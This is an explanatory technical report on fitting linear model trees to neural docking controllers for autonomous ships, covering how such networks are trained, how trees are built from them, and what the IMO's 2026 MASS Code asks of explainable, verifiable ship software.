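# Transparent surrogate models for certifying neural controllers in autonomous vessels

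## Neural controllers on ships and the trees that approximate them

A neural controller is a neural network that maps a vessel's measured state, such as its position, heading and speed, to commands for its thrusters or rudder. Such networks can steer and dock ships, but an authority that has to approve a ship learns little from reading the long lists of numbers inside them. Engineers can instead study a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to reproduce the network's outputs. Researchers working on ships have mostly tried the linear model tree, a decision tree with a short formula at the end of each branch. The network usually continues to steer the ship, so the value of a finding about the tree depends largely on how far it also holds for the network.

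### How a network learns to steer

A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons connected in sequence. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the result. In many controllers, it passes on zero if the result is negative, a rule called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Training sets the weights and constants, which determine everything the network does.

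Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error. The network steers a vessel, usually a simulated one, and the designer's formula computes a numerical reward after each command, so nobody has to label each command right or wrong. The training program adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of successive steps and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

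The survey of earlier work in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) shows that many learned ship controllers are trained with one algorithm of this family, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO limits how much one round of training can change the network. For each command tried, it computes ρ, the updated network's probability of giving that command divided by the old network's, and A, an estimate of how much better than expected the command turned out. It then maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A), where "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the term for a better-than-expected command stops growing once the command's probability has risen by a fifth.

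Neural controllers trained in simulation can work on real vessels. Jiang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Platform Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles via Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single network on a simple equation of motion while widely varying the simulated vessel's dynamics. Training took about half an hour on one consumer graphics card. Without retraining, the network steered two real vessels, of 22 kg and 5 kg, around a test course with an average position error of 4.0 cm on each. A conventional controller tuned to each vessel had errors of 4.6 and 4.1 cm, respectively. Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Sea*, used a PPO-trained network to control the heading of a 17-ton vessel at 10 knots, with an operator in the cabin who could take over.

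### The NTNU docking controller

The work on approximating ship controllers with trees grew out of one neural network, which Ella-Lovise Rørvik trained for a 2020 master's thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2021) describes the network in detail. Its task is to bring a vessel from up to 400 metres away to a berth in a simulated Trondheim harbour and hold it there, but not to tie it up.

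The network has nine inputs: the distances to the berth along and across the ship's own axis, the heading error, forward speed, sideways speed, rate of turn, the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, and a yes-or-no flag for contact with an obstacle. The flag matters only in training, so the trees don't use it and some later descriptions count eight inputs. Two hidden layers of 400 ReLU neurons each connect the inputs to five outputs. Four of these are the force (−70 to 100 kN) and angle (up to 90 degrees to either side) of each of two rotating thrusters at the stern, and the fifth is the force of a fixed sideways thruster at the bow (up to 50 kN either way). A hyperbolic tangent limits every output to the range from −1 to 1 before scaling.

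Rørvik built the reward from several terms. One rewards being close to the berth, another rewards the right heading once the ship is near, and a third penalises closeness to obstacles, with a penalty of 600 for contact. With only these three terms, the ship stayed away from its berth because the quay beside it counts as an obstacle. Adding a fourth term that rewards reducing the distance to the berth fixed this. Training was also done in stages. The controller first trained on holding a position, berthing from close by and approaching from outside the harbour, and training on the full task built on those results. PPO settled on a stable policy after about 6 million interactions, each consisting of a state, a command and a reward. Each attempt lasted at most 2,500 steps, so this amounts to at least 2,400 docking attempts.

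The simulator is much simpler than a real harbour. It treats the vessel as a rigid body that can move forwards and sideways and rotate, under the equation M·(dν/dt) + D·ν = τ, where ν is the velocity relative to the water, M the mass matrix, D a constant damping matrix and τ the thruster forces. The model leaves out external forces such as wind and waves. The reward ignores the international collision regulations (COLREGs), and Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2021), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, add that it also ignores harbour speed limits. The simulation is stricter than reality in one respect, because any contact with the quay ends the attempt as a failure, although real ships may bump it gently.

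Cui and colleagues come closest to testing how much the missing weather matters. They also tested a network at sea that had trained without randomised currents, and its path oscillated. A version with no memory of past states did worse, with erratic manoeuvres and collisions, in trials where the fixed obstacles and coastline were virtual. The NTNU network trained without disturbances and uses only the present state, so in principle it shares both weaknesses. But it has thrusters that can push in any direction, and it works at docking speed, where disturbances move a ship more. The comparison is therefore a reason for caution about real water, but it can't show how this controller would perform there.

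### Why the weights do not show the behaviour

Judging by its layer sizes, the docking network has about 166,000 weights and constants. Anyone with the network's file can compute the exact command for any one state. It is harder to determine what holds across many states, such as whether the ship always slows down near the quay.

*Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) describes the structure that makes a ReLU network's weights hard to interpret. At a given input, each ReLU neuron is either active or outputs zero. As long as that on-off pattern stays the same, the whole network computes a single linear formula, Wx + b, where x is the list of inputs, W a matrix and b a list of constants. Each pattern that can occur defines one region of the input space, with its own linear formula. (The docking network's final hyperbolic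 tangent makes the output nonlinear within each region but doesn't change the regions themselves.) A weight has no meaning of its own because it contributes to the formula in some regions and drops out in others.

The number of patches can be enormous. Cohan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that caps the average number, for a network before training, at the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs, which is around 10²⁶ for 800 neurons and nine inputs. This is only an upper limit, and their own measurements are mildly encouraging for approximating such a network. Along the path of a fully trained controller for a simulated running robot, the number of patches crossed grew by only about half over training. Even a complete map of the patches would not be enough to show whether a ship will hit the quay, because the ship and its controller form a closed loop in which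 each command changes the next state, and the outcome depends on hundreds of commands in a row.

Recent work has made network weights easier to read. In late 2025 the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) still described reverse-engineering networks as limited to toy models and small fragments of larger ones. A year later Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave raw weights to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model. According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication study, Astra named the game that each of four small networks played. It also repaired a simulated car's controller, which has 171,664 weights and is nearly the same size as the docking network. Astra changed 3.5% of the weights, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

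Other results from the same month show the limits of this kind of reading. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, on image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. The model's local arithmetic was accurate, but it guessed meanings from familiar datasets. When Ahmed shuffled the order of the output classes, the model still found which outputs belonged together but misnamed every pair it tried to interpret. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and Yang that Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably and did worse at 3,457. An AI model can now often tell what a network is for, and sometimes repair it. But none of these experiments produced what an approving authority would want, a checked statement about what a controller does across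 a whole range of states.

### Surrogates and linear model trees

Developers build a surrogate by running the network, recording the commands it gives in different states, and fitting a simpler model to that data. They do not need access to the network's weights.

A decision tree is a natural choice for the simpler model. It applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one input with a threshold, until it reaches an end point, or leaf. The leaf holds a constant in a plain decision tree and a linear formula in a linear model tree (LMT). An invented LMT, for example, could compute thrust in kilonewtons from distance to the berth in metres and forward speed in metres per second. Its only test is whether the distance is 50 metres or less.

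- If yes: thrust = 0.8 × distance − 20 × speed.
- If no: thrust = 50 − 15 × speed.

At 200 metres and 2 m/s, the tree commands 20 kN ahead. At 30 metres and the same speed, it commands 16 kN astern, and a reader can easily see that this is because the ship is close and moving too fast. A plain tree with two leaves could give only one fixed thrust inside 50 metres and another outside. The example shares a flaw with real LMTs. At 2 m/s, the thrust drops from 20 kN to zero as the ship crosses the 50-metre line, because neighbouring formulas need not give the same thrust at their boundary. Gjærum and colleagues saw similar abrupt changes in the docking trees whenever the active leaf changed.

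The tree and the network are both piecewise functions, or nearly so. The network's pieces have slanted boundaries that depend on hundreds of neurons. The tree has far fewer pieces, and each is a box that a person can write down as a list of limits, such as a distance within a given range and a speed below a given value.

Other explanation methods include LIME, which fits a small, temporary model around each decision, and SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for a decision among the inputs. *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* (2021) applied both, along with LMTs, to a docking network. The LMT is attractive to an approving authority because one fixed model covers the whole task and runs fast enough to use while the ship moves.

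### Three senses of transparency

People often call decision trees transparent without saying what they mean. The NTNU papers use three senses of the word, taken from a survey of explainable AI. A model is simulatable if a person can understand it as a whole, decomposable if they can understand each part without further tools, and algorithmically transparent if they can analyse it with mathematical tools.

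The invented tree above is all three, but the docking trees are not simulatable. The first had 681 leaves, and Gjærum and colleagues concede that even their later, smaller trees are too big. The most accurate of those has 312 leaves, each with five formulas, and each formula has eight inputs plus a constant. That makes about 14,000 coefficients, less than a tenth of the network's count but far more than anyone can hold in mind. The trees are still decomposable, since a person can follow one path to one leaf and read the formulas there.

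The tree also retains algorithmic transparency, which may be the most important kind for certification because proof tools depend on it. The definition is loose, however. A ReLU network also consists of mathematically tractable linear pieces, so the tree's advantage is probably that it takes less computation to analyze, because it has fewer pieces with simpler boundaries.

### Four uses of a surrogate

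A surrogate can explain the network, be verified in its place, replace it, or trigger an alarm when their outputs differ. Evidence that is ample for one use may offer little support for another.

The NTNU group built its trees to explain the network's commands. The network steers while the tree runs alongside on the same inputs, and the formula in the active leaf yields a feature attribution, a number for how much each input contributed to the command. According to Gjærum's doctoral thesis, *Machine learning in robotics*, the validity of such explanations depends on how similar the tree is to the network. Explaining a command therefore requires evidence that the two agree closely around the state in question, but a poor match at the far end of the harbour does no harm. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues,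 2022) presents a method that relies less on this agreement. The tree only proposes a "what if" case, a nearby state in which the command should differ, and the network then computes the command for that state. The answer is true of the network even where the tree is inaccurate, although an inaccurate tree may overlook a better example.

Verification needs much stronger evidence. Suppose an engineer proves that the tree never commands thrust towards the quay when the ship is within ten metres of it. The proof doesn't apply to the network without an error bound, which limits how much the outputs of the tree and the network can differ anywhere in that region. A small average error is not enough, because the network could still command thrust towards the quay in a particular state.

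If a tree replaces the network as the ship's controller, it no longer matters how closely the tree matches the network. Gjærum and colleagues point out that the attributions would then be exactly right, because they would describe the controller itself. An NTNU thesis on a related steering task, *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees*, likewise suggests that trees could replace networks if an expert is satisfied with their behaviour and transparency. The evidence must come from tests in which the tree controls the ship, measuring how reliably the ship docks and how often it hits something. In the docking study, the network outperformed its trees, so replacing it would have made the controller more transparent but worse at handling the ship.

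The alarm is the least developed of the four. In their first paper, Gjærum and colleagues noticed that the tree's output differed most clearly from the network's in runs where the network failed, and suggested that a system could detect the deviation and alert an overseer. A tree that copied the network perfectly would be useless for this, because their outputs would never differ. An operator needs to know how often a deviation precedes a failure, how often it is a false alarm, and how many failures happen without one. The paper doesn't report these counts or establish why the outputs differ. The network may have had no good strategy for those states, or the tree may have had too little data from them. In the second case, the alarm would go off in unfamiliar situations whether or not the network was steering badly.

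## What the rules ask before an autonomous ship may sail

A surrogate helps a ship gain approval only if the approving authority accepts it as evidence. The main international text on autonomous ships, the 2026 code from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), does not mention surrogate models, neural networks or machine learning. However, software should be explainable under the code, and applicants may propose their own verification methods. A developer can therefore offer a surrogate as evidence, but the code does not specify how much weight the authority should give it.

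### Who approves what

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency, writes the conventions and codes for international shipping. Its main safety treaty is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). The flag state, not IMO, certifies individual ships; it is the country that registers the ship. A flag state can delegate surveys and the issuing of certificates to a classification society, which also sets its own technical rules for ships.

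The same division of work applies to autonomous ships under the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code), printed as Annex 16 in the addendum to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). The flag state, or an organisation it recognises, surveys the ship and issues a MASS Safety Certificate. A record attached to the certificate lists the autonomous functions, the limits within which the ship may use them, the division of tasks between people and machines, and any permitted deviations from other rules.

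A remote operations centre, from which staff on shore can steer or supervise ships, needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. The flag states of those ships certify the centre, according to *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary of the session by the Norwegian classification society DNV. A centre that serves ships flagged in three countries may therefore have to satisfy three authorities.

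Before adoption, some delegations asked whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue provisional certificates for sea trials. The adopted text gives this task to "the Administration", which in SOLAS means the government of the flag state. The adopting resolution still leaves room for governments, including those of coastal states, to require additional measures in their own jurisdictions.

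### The earlier route through equivalence

Most ship safety rules were written for ships with a crew on board. Before the MASS Code, applicants usually sought approval for autonomous ships under MSC.1/Circ.1455, the IMO's 2013 guidelines for approving "alternatives and equivalents". Under these guidelines, the applicant shows that a design that departs from a rule is at least as safe as one that follows it.

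*Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* (Murray, Rødseth and colleagues, 2022) describes how authorities adapted this route. The guidelines of the Norwegian Maritime Authority, DNV and the French classification society Bureau Veritas all drew largely on the circular. They called for a systematic risk assessment of the planned operation and its equipment, but did not treat AI in detail. DNV also had separate guidance on data-driven models, but the researchers thought it was not connected to the approval of autonomous ships. Developers were left to verify the AI system's performance themselves.

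This is harder for a learned system than for ordinary ship equipment. Approval normally establishes how a piece of equipment will behave. A learned model's behaviour depends on its training data, so a fixed list of test cases may miss the situations it handles badly. Its performance may also change, for example after retraining. Murray and colleagues considered it infeasible to guarantee performance in every situation, and unrealistic to certify a system that keeps learning in service. A docking network whose weights stay fixed after training does not learn in service, but it can still meet situations that the tests did not cover.

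The circular is still in use. Under the MASS Code, the approval process should follow the circular's main principles, and the final approval step should follow its approach.

### Status and scope of the MASS Code

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), and it has applied since 1 July 2026. It is not mandatory, so its provisions are phrased as what applicants and authorities "should" do. The first two parts contain general provisions for every autonomous ship, and the third sets goals for particular functions, such as navigation and mooring.

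The Code covers cargo ships under SOLAS chapter I where the flag state considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. It excludes warships and high-speed cargo craft. IMO also invites governments to apply it, as far as practicable, to ships of less than 500 gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume. The Code would apply to the 17-ton vessel on which Cui and colleagues tested their heading controller only if a government accepted that invitation.

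The Code applies to individual autonomous functions, even on a ship where the crew handles everything else. Technology that augments or replaces work the crew would otherwise do brings a ship under the Code, but better automation alone does not. A fully crewed cargo ship that left docking to a neural network would therefore probably fall under the Code.

### From first design to certificate

The approval process has five steps, which may overlap.

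| Step | What the applicant provides |
|---|---|
| Preliminary design development | A description of the planned operation, early design documents, a high-level risk assessment and a draft of the requirements the ship must meet |
| Preliminary design approval | A full risk assessment, the division of tasks between people and machines, a list of deviations from existing rules, and a plan for verification and validation |
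| Testing and simulation | Test procedures in advance, then reports that link the results to the plan and the design documents |
| Final approval | Final design documents, test evidence and a summary of why the ship is as safe as a conventional one |
| Operation | Updated documents, and a new risk assessment for any part of the operation that changes |

The standard throughout the Code is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". The Code does not define this level with an accident rate or any other number, and the applicant agrees on the evaluation criteria with the flag state.

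For a neural controller, the verification and validation plan is probably the most important document. It should cover the high-risk functions, the system's reaction to faults, and incorrect or unexpected inputs, including their order and timing. For a docking network, one test could freeze the measured distance to the berth at 40 metres while the ship keeps moving.

IMO defines verification as "testing and evaluation" to show that a system meets its technical requirements at a given stage of development. Validation is testing and evaluation to show that the ship and its systems are effective, dependable and safe in real operation. In computer science, "verification" often means a mathematical proof that a program has some property. Such a proof about a controller could plausibly count as evaluation under IMO's definition, but the Code does not require one.

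The Code recommends model tests or simulations before the first full-scale test, but these should not replace full-scale testing. The NTNU docking studies took place in simulation, so their results could support an application but not complete one. The flag state can issue a provisional certificate for sea trials in a set area and period. By then, the individual systems must have passed their tests and the authority must have accepted any simulation results. The applicant should also plan extra protection during the trials, such as a different mode of operation from the one intended for the finished ship.

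Approval does not carry over automatically to new software. Software updates that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability can count as major modifications, which call for an additional survey. The operator should also re-evaluate the description of the planned operation whenever software changes. The Code does not mention retraining, but a retrained network is changed software. A surrogate fitted to the old network would not be evidence about the new one, so the developer would have to fit another and measure its fidelity.

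### Risks and operating limits

The risk assessment should cover random, systematic and systemic hazards. A random failure might be a broken sensor. The Code defines a systematic failure as the result of inadequate work processes, and a systemic failure as the result of flaws in the system's structure, including unforeseen interactions between its parts. If a network steers badly in a situation its developers left out of training, the failure could count as systematic even though no component has broken. The Code refers applicants to several established methods, including IEC 61508, a functional safety standard, and STPA, a method for finding hazards in the interactions between a system's parts.

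Safeguards should consist mainly of independent layers, and their number should be proportional to the risk. The assessment should also consider events that affect several systems at once. A surrogate tree that reads the same sensors as the network is not an independent safeguard against a sensor fault, because both would compute their commands from the same wrong position.

The Code describes operating limits at two levels. The Operational Envelope sets out the capabilities and limits of the whole ship, including its waters, traffic, weather and modes of operation. Each autonomous system has an Operational Design Domain, the conditions in which it can work as intended, such as a maximum wind speed and wave height. The system should be able to detect whether it is still within its domain.

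If the wind exceeds the limits of a docking controller's domain but a person can safely take over, the ship is in a degraded state and can continue within its envelope. If the ship as a whole leaves its envelope, it should enter a fallback state, a response planned and tested in advance. If the fallback state does not contain the situation, contingency plans apply.

These limits also determine which states a surrogate must be tested in. Suppose the approved domain allows docking in a wind of 10 metres per second. Wind is not an input to the NTNU network, but it would push the ship into combinations of position, heading and sideways speed that rarely occur in still air. A surrogate tested only on data from a windless simulator could match the network closely in those tests and still be untested in many of the states the approval covers.

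Chapter 8 also covers human oversight. Crew and remote operators should be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions where appropriate, and intervene. They should have enough time and information to take over. A human master remains responsible for the ship in every mode of operation. A tree that showed an operator why the network was commanding full thrust could help, if the explanation was correct and the operator could use it in time.

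The adopted Code's definition of autonomy is compatible with human supervision. Equipment counts as autonomous if it can determine control actions without human intervention "under specified conditions", and a network that docks the ship while an operator stands by meets that description. Working from an advanced draft, the legal scholar Shani Friedman (2026) argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that required human oversight conflicts with the definition of an autonomous ship, and questions whether a fully autonomous function can exist in practice. This objection is stronger for a ship that nobody supervises, which the Code does not appear to allow.

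### What "explainable" means in the Code

Two provisions deal directly with transparency. In a single sentence in the chapter on system design, IMO asks for transparency in system operations and decision-making. In the chapter on software, it goes further and asks for software that is "transparent and explainable" throughout its working life, including "all decision-making processes", so that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates. The means include auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation.

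The provision can be read in two ways. The broader reading requires that someone be able to explain each decision, such as why the ship turned to port at a given moment. The reference to "all decision-making processes" supports this. The narrower reading requires only good documentation and training, because the provision goes on to describe an understanding of the technology and its development rather than the reasons for individual commands. A neural controller could satisfy the narrower reading without a surrogate, but the broader one would be much harder to satisfy without a surrogate or some other explanation method.

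On either reading, IMO's Code does not state how closely an explanation must match the software's behaviour, who should be able to follow it, or how quickly it must be available. An applicant could present a tree that matches the network poorly, and the authority would have to notice the problem without a set threshold to judge it against.

Several other provisions affect neural controllers without naming them:

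- Developers should test software for reliability and robustness throughout its life.
- Operators should be able to check the accuracy of the system's output at any time during operation.
- The ship should store data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct its operations and automated decisions.
- Designers should prevent "unintended bias", a requirement the Code states in one sentence and does not explain.

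The data requirement could be useful for surrogates. If the log holds the network's inputs, its commands and the software version, an investigator can later rerun any decision, compute the tree's explanation and check whether the tree and the network agreed on it.

For software quality, the Code refers to standards on functional safety, navigation equipment, cyber security and conventional software engineering. None of these standards has machine learning in its title.

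Under the navigation chapter, an autonomous navigation system should have a means of following the collision regulations, and operators should be able to override it immediately by means independent of the system. The reward used to train the NTNU controller ignored those regulations, so another system or a person would have to handle compliance. A surrogate can't fix this, because even a perfect copy of the network would have the same gap.

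### Whether a surrogate counts as evidence

The Code does not mention surrogates, and neither requires nor rules them out. It is technology-neutral, and a conventional program with fixed rules could also meet its definition of autonomous. Descriptions of the Code overstate its focus on AI. IMO's announcement, *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), refers to the integration of "AI-enabled" ships, and Friedman infers that the definition of autonomy "suggests AI control".

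The rules still leave room for new kinds of evidence. An applicant may ask to use different testing and verification methods, which the flag state should then approve. The flag state may also accept an alternative approval process. A developer could therefore include a surrogate in the verification plan and ask the authority to agree in advance on what it would show.

The certificate states that the ship's autonomous functions "have been demonstrated to be safe". This wording suggests that if the network performs the docking, the applicant would have to show that any evidence about the tree also applies to the network. If the tree replaced the network, the authority could assess the tree like other control software, and its readable formulas would probably make the explainability provisions easier to meet.

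Murray and colleagues argue that explainable AI, a narrower operating envelope and a timely handover to a human operator could ease approval. This is their judgement, not a rule of any authority. They consider AI better suited to detecting objects than to making navigation decisions, so the explanation methods they describe include heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced a network. They also warn that explanations an operator doesn't understand may make matters worse. That is a serious concern for a tree with hundreds of leaves and thousands of coefficients.

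### Classification societies and other industries

The survey of class guidance by Murray and colleagues dates from 2022, and classification societies have issued more guidance since. In 2023, for example, DNV published recommended practices on the assurance of machine learning and of AI-enabled systems. An owner or authority can choose whether to apply a recommended practice, whereas a ship must meet the class rules to be classed. The MASS Code doesn't mention surrogates, but that doesn't settle what a particular society would accept for a learned control function. A developer would do best to agree with the society on what it will accept before the verification plan goes to the flag state.

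Aviation and road transport have guidance that specifically addresses machine learning. The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, describes "learning assurance", a documented process for managing training data, training the model and verifying the result. It also distinguishes the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need from those that pilots need during a flight. That distinction would be useful for ships, since an operator with ten seconds to read an explanation may have no use for a 312-leaf decision tree that an engineer could spend a week studying.

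In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization issued ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and AI for road vehicles. It supplements the industry's existing safety standards and covers topics such as training data and the safety argument for an AI component. Neither the specification nor those standards apply to ships, but a maritime applicant could borrow methods from both and propose them to the flag state.

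The EU's AI Act applies to ship equipment mostly indirectly. Under the version adopted in 2024, most of the requirements for high-risk AI do not apply directly to AI in equipment covered by the Marine Equipment Directive, the EU law on equipment for EU-flagged ships. Instead, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it sets future technical specifications and testing standards under the directive. A neural controller that counts as a safety component of marine equipment could therefore face AI Act requirements later, through maritime standards.

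### The timetable to a binding code

The committee plans to replace the voluntary Code with a mandatory one after an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies report how the voluntary version works in practice. According to the main volume of IMO's report on the May 2026 session, the working group ran out of time to discuss a framework for this phase, and the committee passed the task to its next session.

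IMO's invitation, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026), gives dates for that session later this month, so as of early December 2026 the committee has decided nothing about the framework. The working group's draft instructions are to design the framework, a reporting template and specifications for a data repository, and to prepare requests to other IMO bodies. They do not mention machine learning. One of the papers set aside for the phase, from South Korea, is about AI for maintenance support.

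Work on the mandatory code should begin in 2028. The committee aims to adopt it by 1 July 2030, together with a new chapter of SOLAS, and to bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. The working group kept 2032 but acknowledged that it was ambitious. DNV describes 2032 as the earliest date and notes that the committee could adopt the code before the experience-building phase is complete.

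The reporting template may matter more to developers of surrogates than the final date. If it covers which verification methods applicants used and how authorities judged them, the first approvals of neural controllers could provide evidence for a rule on surrogates. If it covers only operating data and accidents, the drafters of the mandatory code will have little evidence for such a rule.

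## Building a linear model tree from a neural controller

A linear model tree is built from examples, each pairing a recorded state with the network's command in that state. For their later docking trees, Gjærum and colleagues ran the network from 1,000 different starting points. They used 800 of the runs to build trees, 50 to choose between them and 150 to test them. The tree-building algorithm uses no information about the network beyond the examples, so an unrepresentative set will produce a poor tree.

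### Growing the tree

The algorithm starts with a single node that holds all the examples and proceeds as follows.

1. Fit a linear formula to the examples in each new node by ordinary least squares, which finds the coefficients with the smallest total squared difference from the network's commands.
2. Look for the best way to split each node. For every input, lay a grid of evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest value in the node. Each threshold divides the examples into two groups. Fit a formula to each group and add up the two errors.
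3. Choose one node and split it at its best threshold.
4. Repeat until the tree has a set number of leaves, or until no remaining split both lowers the error and leaves a minimum number of examples on each side.

In symbols, step 2 picks the input j and threshold t that minimise loss(D_L) + loss(D_R), where D_L contains the node's examples with xⱼ ≤ t and D_R those with xⱼ > t. The output of the finished tree is

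f(x) = Σ_l 1_l(x) · (w_l0 + w_l1·x₁ + … + w_lF·x_F),

where the sum runs over all leaves l, F is the number of inputs and the w's are the fitted coefficients. The factor 1_l(x) equals 1 if the state x passes every test on the path to leaf l, and 0 otherwise. Only one leaf contributes to any given command.

The published description of step 3 is ambiguous. Gjærum and colleagues write that they choose the node whose split improves the loss most, but their formula selects the node whose two children have the largest combined loss. These rules can pick different nodes, so anyone reproducing the trees would need the original code.

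The algorithm limits the number of leaves instead of using the more common limit on depth. This lets it make many splits near the berth, where manoeuvres are intricate, and few in open water. A tree of uniform depth would be either too coarse near the berth or needlessly detailed in open water.

### An example with five points

Take the function y = |x| and five examples, at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The best single line is flat, at y = 1.2. It misses the points by 0.8, 0.2, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.8, for a mean squared error of 0.56.

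The algorithm then tries thresholds. A split at −1.5 isolates one point, and fitting the best line to the other four reduces the mean squared error to 0.24. A split at 0 puts −2, −1 and 0 on the left, where y = −x fits exactly, and 1 and 2 on the right, where y = x fits exactly. No error remains, so the algorithm stops. If the developer had required three examples per leaf, the algorithm could not have split the five points, and the error would have stayed at 0.56.

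Any threshold from −1 up to, but not including, 1 fits these five points without error, so the examples alone don't show that the split should be at 0. If the grid contained −0.9 and the algorithm chose it, the tree would use y = x at −0.5 and return −0.5 instead of 0.5. A tree that fits the examples perfectly can still be wrong between them, and a docking tree could make such mistakes wherever the recorded runs are sparse.

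### What greedy search misses

The algorithm is greedy, meaning it takes the best split available at each step and never reconsiders it. Most tree-building algorithms are greedy because finding the best possible tree for a data set is an NP-complete problem, and nobody knows a method for such problems that stays fast as they grow.

An algorithm that requires every split to reduce the error can miss a very good split that only becomes available after one that looks useless. Suppose three inputs each take the value −1 or 1, and the command is their product. The best single linear formula for the eight combinations is a constant zero, with a mean squared error of 1. Splitting on any one input leaves the error at 1 on both sides, so the algorithm stops. Splitting on the first input and then on the second would give four leaves that fit perfectly, because within each leaf the command is plus or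 minus the third input.

Gjærum and colleagues added random variation of up to 2% to the thresholds and to the choice of the next node. Each run then builds a slightly different tree, so a developer can do many runs in parallel and keep the best result. This helps when two options are nearly tied, but it would not help in the three-input example, where no first split gives any improvement. Taken literally, the formula also shifts a threshold by only a fiftieth of one grid step, so the resulting trees stay close to the greedy tree.

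Outliers cause a separate problem, because the grid stretches from the lowest value to the highest. If distances range from 0 to 400 metres, a grid of 20 steps has a threshold every 20 metres. A single faulty reading of 4,000 metres would widen the steps to 200 metres and leave almost no thresholds in the range where the ship manoeuvres.

### Balanced data and the first tree

Gjærum and colleagues found that getting a balanced data set was the most important and hardest part of the work. The number of examples a region needs depends on how nonlinear the network's behaviour is there, which the developer doesn't know in advance. Recorded runs also contain far more of some states than others. With the docking network in control, the ship usually reached the berth by about step 800 and then repeated a cycle of states. In a full run of 2,500 steps, about two thirds of the examples would come from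 after it arrived.

Their first solution was to alternate between sampling and building trees. They built the first tree from states drawn at random from the whole input space. They then used it to steer the simulated ship, added samples from the failed runs, and built a new tree from the enlarged set. After ten rounds, they compared the trees on separate validation data and kept the ninth.

The resulting tree had 681 leaves, the shallowest reached after 5 tests and the deepest after 15. The method was slow because each round required new simulations and a new tree, and the data set grew each time. A somewhat different sample could also produce a noticeably different tree.

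### Ordered splitting

Later in 2021, Gjærum and colleagues replaced this procedure with a simpler one that restricts which inputs the algorithm may split on. The algorithm first looks for a valid split among the distances to the berth and the heading error. If it finds none, it tries the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, and if that also fails, the forward, sideways and turning speeds. The researchers chose this order to resemble the logic of a ship's guidance system. They acknowledge that other orders might work and that they had no systematic way of choosing one.

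Restricting which inputs the trees could split on made them smaller and more accurate, and removed the need for repeated sampling. The restricted tree with 312 leaves has about a third of the average error of an unrestricted tree with 467.

| Tree | Inputs considered at each split | Deepest leaf | Shallowest leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 681 leaves (first paper) | All | 15 | 5 |
| 467 leaves | All | 16 | 3 |
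| 312 leaves | In order | 12 | 3 |
| 100 leaves | In order | 11 | 3 |

The narrower search gives a better tree, even though considering fewer inputs at any single node can't reduce the error on the building data by more than considering all of them. Early splits on position may make better splits possible further down, which a greedy search would miss, or the unrestricted search may fit chance patterns in the sample. Gjærum and colleagues did not test which explanation is right. For a different vessel or task, a developer would have to try several orders and compare the results.

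Gjærum and colleagues timed the two algorithms only on small trees. With 10 leaves, ordered splitting took 53 seconds and the unrestricted search took 75. With 50 leaves, they took 118 and 171 seconds. If each further leaf took as long as those between 10 and 50, ordered splitting would build the 312-leaf tree in about nine minutes, and probably less, because nodes further down hold fewer examples. A developer could easily rebuild such a tree after every retraining of the network.

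The number of leaves is a matter of judgement. In the NTNU thesis on path following, Carbone found that deeper trees matched the network better but were less transparent. The number of inputs is a poor guide to how many leaves a tree needs. For a simulated pendulum with only three inputs and one output, Gjærum and colleagues used a tree with 220 leaves, more than twice as many as their smaller docking tree.

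### One tree or five

The docking network outputs five commands. A developer can build a separate tree for each command or a single tree with five formulas in each leaf. The NTNU group used a single tree, at first mainly because it was simpler and faster to build. With a single tree, the algorithm evaluates each split by the average error over all five commands. The developer must therefore scale the commands to a common range, because an error of 5 kN and an error of 5 degrees are not otherwise comparable.

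The group found a better reason to use a shared tree when it later compared ways of building model trees for robots (*Neurocomputing*, 2023). Trees needed multiple outputs to capture how coupled commands depend on each other, and a thruster's force and angle are coupled in this way. Suppose that, close to the berth, the network quickly changes a stern thruster from 20 kN sideways to 80 kN straight ahead. Separate trees might place the change in force at 50 metres and the change in angle at 47. For those three metres, they would command 80 kN sideways, a violent push that the network never commands. A shared tree avoids this by changing both formulas at the same boundary.

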